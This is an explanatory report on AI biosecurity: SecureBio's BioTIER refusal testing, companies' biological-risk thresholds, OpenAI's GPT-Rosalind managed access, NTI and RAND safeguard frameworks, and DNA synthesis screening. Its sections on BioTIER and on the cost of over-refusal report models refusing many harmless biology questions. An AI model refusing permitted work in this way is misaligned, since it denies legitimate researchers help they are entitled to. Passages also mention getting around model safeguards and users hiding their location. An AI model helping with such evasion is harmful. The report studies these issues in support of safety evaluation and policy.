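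The comparison is only fair if the testers run each test the same way. On 30 October OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae, because that model could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. The 2.4-point error was close in size to the three-point improvement between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test. SecureBio now runs its tests with identical configurations.

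The index is useful for noticing a trend, but it has no built-in threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. The statistical method also gives more weight to tests that better separate strong models from weak ones, which may have little to do with how dangerous the tested skills are.

Old tests also stop being informative once every leading model does well on them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a related statistical method and found that many biology tasks had reached this point. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average that includes many easy tasks could therefore hide the progress that matters most.

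### BioTIER and the two ways to fail

BioTIER, another SecureBio test, measures which prompts a model will answer, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). The prompts fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
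|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions close to risky subjects | Everyone |

Each model gets two scores. The "refuse" score is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it refuses, and the "permit" score is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100% on "refuse" and 0% on "permit", so a developer can't do well on both just by blocking all questions about biology.

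SecureBio put each prompt to each model ten times. A request blocked by the company's own system counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three other AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with a warning attached still counted as an answer, while vague general information counted as a refusal.

The 52 models in the study had refuse scores ranging from 5.6% to 96.4%, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refuse score but answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share. Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models failed to answer were close to dangerous subjects, so a virologist would probably notice the problem more than a biologist in an unrelated field would.

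Sorting the prompts by theme also revealed a gap that many models shared. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues left unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A developer who looks only at a model's overall score could easily miss such a gap.

The results also show that a user could get many more answers by switching to a less restrictive model. The least restrictive one gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the 398. But BioTIER does not check whether an answer is correct or would help anyone in a laboratory, so a model that gives poor answers may be less dangerous than its score suggests.

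BioTIER also uses only single questions in English and does not include jailbreaks, so a determined user might get more out of a model than the refuse score implies. Several AI companies and two philanthropic funders helped pay for its development. Marshall and colleagues report that the funders had no say over the prompts, methods or paper.

### What happens after release

A company can change a model's safeguards at any time, so a test before release may soon be out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, weeks after the first tests. Claude Opus 4.8's scores hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. All four models' permit scores changed by about two points at most, so Google made its model refuse many more of the dangerous requests without making it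 noticeably worse at answering harmless ones.

SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly and publishes the results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The largest early change is in Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. These figures support Anthropic's statement that it is reducing its classifiers' false alarms. They also show how strict the safeguards had been, since the model still refused more than two in five harmless prompts after the change.

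Grok 4.7's refuse score moved in the other direction, falling from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, and its permit score rose slightly. For both models, the scores changed because the company's system blocked requests more or less often before the user got an answer. A test done before release would not have shown these changes.

Repeated testing of this kind costs little compared with a laboratory trial, and it needs no special access because SecureBio can use the same service as any customer. But it can't reveal the sort of weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra, because the classifiers hide the model's own behaviour, so finding such weaknesses still requires the developer's cooperation.

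### The companies' own danger levels

A test result leads to action only if somebody has decided in advance what counts as too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have written thresholds for biological risk, and both distinguish between helping novices with known threats and helping with new ones.

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reached High if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. It reached Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

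Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. The company first applied stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons.

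The newest models whose status is public are between the two levels. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at High for biology and chemistry but at Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 and concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Google DeepMind uses a separate scale, on which Gemini 3 Pro reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical one, according to Marshall and colleagues.

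The evidence that a model has not reached the upper level, Critical, is much thinner than the evidence that it has reached the lower one, High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for the two levels. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several newer tests that OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, a company called Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated several-week laboratory project using harmless organisms the model could carry out by itself. OpenAI had not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying.

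OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether the railfree version would suggest new biological threats. They reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is reassuring, but two people are a very small sample, and OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might. The Critical level mainly concerns what a model could do for an expert, who would question it much more thoroughly.

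OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testers can watch a model attempt this on a copy of a real system. No test in biology is as direct and safe, so deciding whether a model has reached the Critical level in biology will depend on judgement for some time.

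AI companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people seeking new weapons, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its models might give people seeking new weapons significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

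Under the old wording, it would have been hard to say that those models were below the threshold. A reasonable argument for the change is that "significantly help" is vague, and a good search engine might meet that standard. But Anthropic made the change itself, when its models were close to the old threshold or past it. Such changes would be easier to trust if an outside body had to approve them.

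### Outside review of a company's reasoning

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra directly. Outsiders can also check a company's argument that its models are safe enough, including evidence withheld from the public version. Andrew Liu of SecureBio did this for the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio calls his review, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, the first of its kind.

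This sort of access matters in biology because much of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. If a company removes the details of a dangerous test from its report, the public can't tell whether it did so for safety or because the results were embarrassing. A reviewer who has seen the full text can give an opinion, without repeating the details, on whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

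METR (2026) reviewed another section of the same report, on the risk from AI that automates research. It published its original review and a second version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also promised to update its review again if the published changes affected its opinions. Publishing both versions is good practice because readers can see what changed after the company responded.

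A reviewer can still miss a problem that the company has not noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms that supplied these workers could not reliably screen out people with dangerous intentions. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records that would have alerted a reviewer to suspicious conversations.

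Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the human side of these conversations, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. These results make that plausible, but the search depended on a model detecting dangerous content, and staff read only 92 of the transcripts it marked.

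The February report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August Anthropic corrected its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and acknowledged that similar problems it did not know about were more likely. It deserves credit for publishing this. But the episode shows why a reviewer needs to be able to inspect how safeguards work in practice, including on internal systems, as well as read the company's account of them.

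### Who can require a test

OpenAI chose to give SecureBio early access and to correct the weakness. SecureBio could have published its findings if OpenAI had ignored them, but it had no power to delay the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio decided on the methods. SecureBio's independence also depends partly on the principles it follows, which are based on AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a check against that standard.

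These rules make an assessment easier to judge, but no standard can make a company take part. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not yet done so.

In the United States, the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not require developers to test for biological risks. SecureBio describes the voluntary seal of approval that Virginia is studying as mainly a signal to consumers. The seal might attract a company that sells to cautious customers, but a developer with reason to expect a bad result would not seek it. It would cover biology only if the verifiers included biological tests.

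The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among these, including the risk that models make weapons easier to develop. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they must always assess this category of risk. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases.

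These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SecureBio lacked this kind of authority in November. But the Act does not require developers to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission could easily reach a conclusion only after the model was on the market.

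The Commission also needs people who can run biological tests. It has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, to monitor how AI might expand access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will supply existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, develop new ones where there are gaps, check their quality and measure how well human experts do on them. SecureBio had earlier won a contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI.

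SecureBio's experience makes it a sensible choice, and using the same tests makes results easier to compare. But a company and its regulator may then both rely on one small organisation's view of which abilities are dangerous. If SecureBio's tests miss a dangerous ability, a second check with the same tests will miss it too. The Commission could reduce this risk by having another member of the consortium design some of the biological tests separately and keep them secret from developers.

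## Access for defenders: OpenAI's Rosalind programme

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a cyber model that the public could not use. The closest counterpart in biology is OpenAI's Rosalind programme. Approved organisations can use GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that answers more of the difficult biology questions OpenAI's public models refuse. The programme began in April 2026 as a product for drug companies and research institutes, and OpenAI added a biodefence programme in May.

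GPT-Rosalind's users now get the same underlying model as OpenAI's ordinary customers, but with fewer refusals. The programme therefore gives them little head start, unlike Glasswing, whose partners got abilities that few others had.

### How a product for drug companies became a biodefence programme

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the early customers. At first, only business customers in the United States could qualify for access. OpenAI tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence would do, and around the 84th at writing new sequences.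 These results are strong, but the best of ten attempts overstates what a user would normally get.

It was unclear why OpenAI restricted this model in particular. A spokesperson told TIME that working with trusted partners let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner, according to *Твърде опасен за хората?*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian account of the TIME article.

On 29 May the company launched Rosalind Biodefense. The programme pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defensive tools, such as models of how a disease spreads and systems that detect outbreaks early. It also gives access to some US and allied government bodies that work on public health and biodefence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names three early partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory works on medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, treatments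 and diagnostic tests. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants to develop vaccines faster.

CEPI had an urgent use for Rosalind. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the World Health Organization had just declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, and that no licensed vaccine existed for that strain. Buntz also lists OpenAI's earlier government deals, including a $200 million pilot with the Defense Department. The new programme may bring the company more government business, but that does not make it less useful to vaccine developers.

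In June OpenAI published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It covers access for defenders, faster countermeasures, early warning, better preparation for outbreaks, and measurement of the results. OpenAI acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, factories and health agencies, and it asks governments to help pay for testing and manufacturing. The plan also mentions respirators and cleaner air. But it has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to carry it out.

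The plan also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI uses the US government's definition, so the limit will change if that definition changes.

### What changed with GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June, by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science data. The gains were modest. On OpenAI's test of medicinal chemistry, the specialised model scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. On a test about real laboratory procedures, the scores were 63.2% and 55.8%. A bigger difference was that OpenAI had trained the specialised model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026).

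GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, according to Infobae's report on the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI added no training data and did no further tuning. It changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. For cybersecurity, by contrast, Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained a version of Astra specifically for authorised research on software flaws.

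GPT-Rosalind-6 still did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests. It scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9%, and 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists, up from 44.0%. OpenAI used the largest reasoning budget it had tried, so customers may see less improvement. The model had no special training, so the extra ability came from Astra, which ordinary customers could also use.

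Defenders get a limited head start. OpenAI released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra to the public only 18 days after GPT-Rosalind-6, so approved biologists were briefly using a specialised product based on an older model than the one everyone else had.

It also limits what the vetting can achieve, because anyone who gets around Astra's safeguards can use the abilities that OpenAI otherwise reserves for vetted biologists. Restricting GPT-Rosalind-6 therefore protects the public only as well as Astra's refusals and classifiers do.

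### What the refusal rates mean

OpenAI measured the difference in refusals using a private multiple-choice test made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and focus on knowledge that people usually get from experience or colleagues. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8%.

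The first two rates are consistent with the models' scores on the same test when refusals count as wrong, which are 63.3% for Astra and 78.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6. If Astra answered 70.8% of the questions, it got about 89% of those right (63.3 ÷ 70.8). The same calculation for GPT-Rosalind-6 gives about 86% (78.3 ÷ 90.6). These results are close, as they should be for models with the same weights, so GPT-Rosalind-6 scored higher mainly because it answered more questions. The check is rough, because the score for GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the most common of 32 answers to each question, and a model may refuse a question on some attempts and answer it on others.

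GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about a third as often as Astra, but five times as often as its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Laboratories that switched from the older model got a more capable one that refused more often, probably because OpenAI had trained the older model to answer such questions and gave the newer one no separate training. OpenAI can vary Astra's refusals without separate weights. Its safety overview for Astra describes training the model so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk. OpenAI may have loosened the limits for GPT-Rosalind-6 in a similar way.

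Some of these refusals were probably right, because the test is about creating threats, so the percentages don't measure over-refusal. A chemist working on a cancer drug would expect far fewer refusals. The percentages also don't show how the models respond when someone openly asks for help with a weapon. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses such requests.

### How OpenAI vets users

An organisation seeking access to GPT-Rosalind-6 must show that it has a legitimate life sciences mission and a credible use for the model, oversees its research properly, and can control who uses the model. OpenAI checks that private applicants are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Government bodies have a separate route, which covers only approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

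Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, that organisation takes on much of the responsibility. It must restrict the model to authorised users and have a qualified person review the model's output before it influences an experiment, a publication or an important decision. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI also required customers to give each user only the access they needed, take precautions against insiders and remove people who no longer had a reason to use the model.

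Human review is more useful against mistakes than against misuse. An experienced biologist could catch the kind of plausible but wrong answer that misled novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. But a scientist with bad intentions could use an answer without showing it to anyone.

OpenAI therefore depends on its customers to know their own staff. It does some checking itself, and it monitored GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for signs of weapons work or activity that did not fit a customer's approved purpose. It could ask for an explanation, reduce the customer's access or withdraw it. OpenAI uses automated monitors to block dangerous answers from its main public models in real time, but it did not do this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. If the model failed to refuse a dangerous request, a user could have the answer before anyone at OpenAI noticed. SecureBio later found this kind of failure in an early version of GPT-6.2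 Astra.

A reasonable argument for turning off the blocking is that legitimate work on dangerous viruses would constantly trigger the classifiers, and approval is of no use to a defender who can't get answers. But turning it off makes the quality of the vetting much more important, and OpenAI both sells the model and decides who qualifies for it.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published its framework for managed access in January, three months before GPT-Rosalind appeared. The framework's checks depend on how dangerous a biological tool is and whether the user gets a full copy or only access through an application programming interface (API), which connects to a model on the developer's servers. With an API, the developer keeps control of the safeguards and can monitor what users ask.

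| Risk level | NTI's example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A tool that predicts whether proteins interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A tool that redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
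| 4, high | A tool trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above the lowest level, NTI allows lighter checks for people who use a tool through an API. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To confirm that someone has a reason to use a tool, the developer would also check their identity more carefully, for example on a video call, and look for evidence that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

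OpenAI's vetting is similar to NTI's checks for using a level 4 tool through an API, in that both require applicants to explain what they want the model for. The main difference is that NTI's checks concern the individual user, while OpenAI mostly checks the organisation. Neither approach is clearly better, because a company knows more about its employees than OpenAI could learn on a video call but may be slow to suspect them.

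NTI wrote its framework for specialised biological tools, but these are becoming harder to distinguish from general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design new proteins using only reasoning and computer code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, though specialised tools helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. If a general model can do much of what a specialised tool does, the same checks should apply to both.

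The framework's biggest weakness is that somebody has to assign the levels, and NTI acknowledges that no established method exists for doing so. NTI does offer examples and risk factors, such as whether a tool can produce designs unlike anything in nature. Many academic developers lack the expertise to assess their own tools, or the staff to keep checking users for years. NTI suggests that shared platforms could check users for them, which would also stop each laboratory from inventing its own rules.

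### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind controls access to AlphaFold 3, its tool for predicting protein structures, partly by separating commercial from non-commercial users. According to NTI, anyone can use a version of it on the company's servers, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. OpenAI did almost the opposite with GPT-Rosalind, offering it first to business customers and later to academic laboratories. Whether someone works for a company is a poor guide to how dangerous they are, so AlphaFold's rule probably protects Google's commercial interests more than it protects the public.

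Anthropic appears to have said much more about access for security professionals than for biologists. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, while Fable redirects most of biologists' questions to an older model. A biologist who works on vaccines may have as good a reason to use the newer model as a security engineer has to use Mythos.

### Who is left out

OpenAI has gradually let more organisations apply for GPT-Rosalind. In June it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic groups, non-profits and small or medium-sized teams could apply to Rosalind Biodefense. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories.

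The academic plan is for universities in the United States, according to Infobae, and GPT-Rosalind-6 did not change who was eligible. Academic laboratories elsewhere can still apply through the main programme, but OpenAI has charged published prices for it since 5 October and expects a level of security that a small laboratory may not have. During the Ebola outbreak, a public health laboratory in Uganda could have needed the model more urgently than most American universities did, yet found it harder to qualify. Giving CEPI access helps such laboratories only indirectly, through whatever CEPI and its partners develop.

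NTI's interviewees also warned that signs of legitimacy, such as publications and an established employer, favour people at wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The framework therefore accepts a reasonable explanation from applicants who lack the usual evidence, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision. This would be fairer but slower, and it would give a dishonest applicant more room to make up a story.

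### What over-refusal costs

People who cannot get GPT-Rosalind have to use public models, which may refuse to discuss parts of their work. Vesti.bg cites chatbots that won't answer questions about what makes the Covid-19 virus spread more easily. Most people never ask this, but a vaccine developer might need to. James Diggans, who leads policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called such refusals frustrating but thought they were the right decision.

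Refusing harmless questions most hinders the people whom a biodefence programme is supposed to help, since the ones that strict models refused in SecureBio's BioTIER test were mostly close to dangerous subjects. But the percentage of questions refused doesn't show how much research is lost. A researcher might lose a few minutes to a refusal if a colleague knows the answer, while a refusal halfway through an AI agent's long overnight analysis could waste the whole run. Researchers may also switch from the strictest models to open-weight ones, which refuse less and which no company monitors. Very strict safeguards could therefore make it harder to notice the few users who are dangerous.

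OpenAI can vary Astra's refusals for different users, which could reduce this problem. Most people could have ordinary limits, verified biologists looser ones, and suspicious accounts stricter ones. But a virologist's questions may look suspicious to an automated system. Flagging the virologist as high risk would make the model less useful to someone who needs it, so they would need a quick way to challenge the decision.

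### Whether identity checks hold

Some users will disguise who they are. In the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, the users hid their countries while asking Claude for help, according to War on the Rocks. The usual ways of estimating a user's location are easy to get around.

These cases are weak evidence about a programme like OpenAI's, because nothing in the disclosure suggests that the users had passed the kind of vetting GPT-Rosalind requires. Hiding a location is also much easier than inventing a research institute with a plausible mission, a publication record and a working security department. OpenAI's checks would probably stop many people who could get an ordinary account under false pretences.

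They would be less effective against a group that already controls a real laboratory. The users in Anthropic's cases were researchers, and a state could give people like them a genuine employer and a respectable project. It might also use the account of an approved organisation. Checking identity documents would not help much in either case, because the documents could be real. A developer would have to notice that the user's questions did not match the approved work.

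Anthropic found these five cases, so monitoring can catch people who hide their location, but nobody outside the company can tell how many others it missed. This is a good reason to combine identity checks with continued monitoring, and to be careful about removing automated blocking for everyone who has passed the checks.

### What defenders have produced so far

OpenAI and its partners did not appear to have published any results from Rosalind Biodefense by early December, six months after it began. The announcements mostly describe plans. Lawrence Livermore was examining how the model could help its scientists interpret data and choose better candidates, while the Johns Hopkins laboratory intended to add it to an existing system. The model's benchmark scores suggest it could be useful for this work, but they don't show that anyone has developed a vaccine sooner.

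Anthropic published detailed figures from Project Glasswing after about six weeks. OpenAI could also report intermediate results, though it would be unfair to expect a finished vaccine from its partners in six months. It could say how many organisations it had approved or rejected, how many candidates had reached laboratory tests, and how those candidates compared with ones that scientists chose without the model. In its action plan, OpenAI called for measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". It also promised to share its findings where this was safe, and publishing these figures would reveal little that could help an attacker.

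Any advantage defenders have may be short-lived. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, a repost of the TIME article, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the leading private ones by three to seven months. On that estimate, an open-weight model as capable as the first GPT-Rosalind would have appeared between mid-July and mid-November. That leaves too little time for vaccine trials, so early access is more likely to help with projects that take weeks or months.

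DNA screening, which aims to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, is one such project. According to The Decoder, two of the programme's early users, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using GPT-Rosalind for this work. Screening is also easier to evaluate than vaccine development, because testers can give a screening system a mixture of harmless and dangerous sequences and count how many of each it stops, with and without the model's help.

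## Safeguards outside the model: RAND's nine measures and the US rules on synthetic DNA

OpenAI can withdraw GPT-Rosalind from a customer who misuses it, but no developer can recall an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. RAND tested several and found that they were about as capable as frontier models but their safeguards failed.

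Open-weight models therefore limit what testing and managed access can achieve. Testing can keep a dangerous model out of circulation only if it happens before release, and someone OpenAI turned down for GPT-Rosalind could download an open-weight model without being vetted.

A government could forbid the release of the most capable open-weight models, but the ban would bind only developers within its jurisdiction. It would also restrict models that Guerra calls a central part of the AI ecosystem, because they support open research and let organisations use AI without relying on another company. She would like developers to build safeguards that users can't remove, but thinks it unclear whether anyone ever will. It is therefore important to have defences that work whichever model an attacker has used.

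### Nine measures against different attackers

In August 2026 RAND (2026) proposed a strategy that combines defences of this kind with safeguards on AI itself. Its nine measures fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Measures | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
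| Control materials | One: wider screening of products that could go into a biological weapon, and of the people who buy them | Individuals with few resources or little expertise |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | States and well-funded groups |
| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring the use of AI models in real time, and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments | Determined attackers who can get past restrictions |

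The strategy is for the worst cases. Guerra said in a RAND (2026) podcast that her team looked at events at least ten times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so ten times that would be about 70 million, within the estimated range for the 1918 influenza pandemic (50 to 100 million). Only a contagious disease could plausibly kill so many people, and some of the measures, such as rapid response to outbreaks, would do little against a poison such as ricin.

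Guerra's team does not expect any single measure to be reliable, so it relies on several to slow an attacker at different points. This works best if the measures fail for different reasons. If an AI company and a DNA supplier both trust a customer because of the same employer's name, both would wrongly trust a dishonest employee, whereas wastewater monitoring would not depend on anyone's judgement of that person.

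### Restricting information and tools

RAND's measures include managed access and safeguards on models, which also appear in OpenAI's programme and NTI's framework. RAND also wants to protect the biological data that developers use to build specialised tools. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Guerra says that drug companies already keep much of their data private, and that she worries more about open data and tools from universities and research institutes. She proposes large public projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can get the datasets most prone to misuse.

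Restricting access to pathogen data has a precedent in human genetics, where researchers often have to apply for access to genome data. But those rules mainly protect the privacy of the people whose DNA is in the dataset. Someone controlling access to pathogen data would have to judge what an applicant might do with it, which is harder. Restrictions also come too late for datasets that people have already copied, and they could slow research.

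Anthropic faced a similar trade-off the week RAND published its strategy. The company announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. It did not make protein design generally available in its most capable model, because it thought such research abilities could also help someone develop a weapon.

### Deterring an attack

Restrictions on models and materials may not stop a state from attacking, so RAND hopes a state would abandon its plan if it expected to be caught or to achieve little. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes a similar strategy for the US, which would discourage attacks by becoming better able to withstand them.

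Attribution, or finding out who was responsible for an attack, is currently the weakest part of these safeguards. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, whose work appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, believes the methods have improved since the 2001 anthrax attacks but the United States is still not fully ready to identify the next attacker. A government that doubts anyone could prove its guilt has less reason to fear retaliation. The commission expects AI to help investigators but also to make attribution harder in some cases.

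Early warning and rapid response don't depend on solving that problem. They limit the harm from an attack by anyone, including someone no threat would deter, and they are just as useful in a natural outbreak. This makes them easier to justify than measures that help only if someone attempts an attack.

### Signals that look harmless alone

If an attacker uses an open-weight model, any warning has to come from someone other than the model's developer, such as a supplier of DNA or equipment. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND's team thinks that signals that look ambiguous to each company can form a recognisable pattern when someone analyses them together.

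In an invented example, an AI company notices an account asking detailed questions about a family of viruses. A DNA supplier receives a first order from a business that registered last month, and a seller of laboratory equipment gets a request to deliver to a rented garage. The questions could come from a student, and a new business may well rent somewhere cheap, so none of the three companies has much reason to call the police.

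Suppose that 100,000 legitimate customers deal with all three companies, and that each of the three signs appears in 1% of them. A company that investigated everyone who showed its own sign would investigate about 1,000 innocent people. If the signs were unrelated, a legitimate customer would have a one-in-a-million chance of showing all three (0.01³), so a combined search would probably flag nobody by mistake.

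In practice the signs are related, because the founder of a small biotechnology company could easily show all three. If one customer in a thousand were such a founder, the combined search would flag about 100 innocent people. That is still a tenth of the number each company would flag on its own, and few enough to check individually.

The companies couldn't easily do this search alone. They may know the same customer by different names, and someone has to match the records, protect information about thousands of innocent people and decide when to act. RAND concludes that this requires a central information-sharing system, which no single organisation can provide, and that governments need to clarify the law. The Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing and reporting as "societal safeguards" that AI developers can help strengthen, but companies may hesitate to share customer data with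 competitors or the authorities without clear legal protection.

### How synthesis screening works

Controls on materials are more developed than the sharing of signals. Researchers often order DNA from specialist companies, which make it from a sequence the customer sends as a text file. A company can screen the order without knowing whether an AI model helped write the sequence, so screening still applies when the customer has used an open-weight model.

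The company's software compares the sequence with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. If the software finds a match, staff can ask the customer for an explanation before deciding whether to fill the order, refuse it or report it.

Neither check is enough alone. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus, so a match doesn't prove bad intentions. A respectable customer may have a dishonest employee, so suppliers check the sequence even when they trust the buyer. The 2024 US rules allowed suppliers to exempt sequences that technically counted as a concern but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Such exemptions spare legitimate customers some delays.

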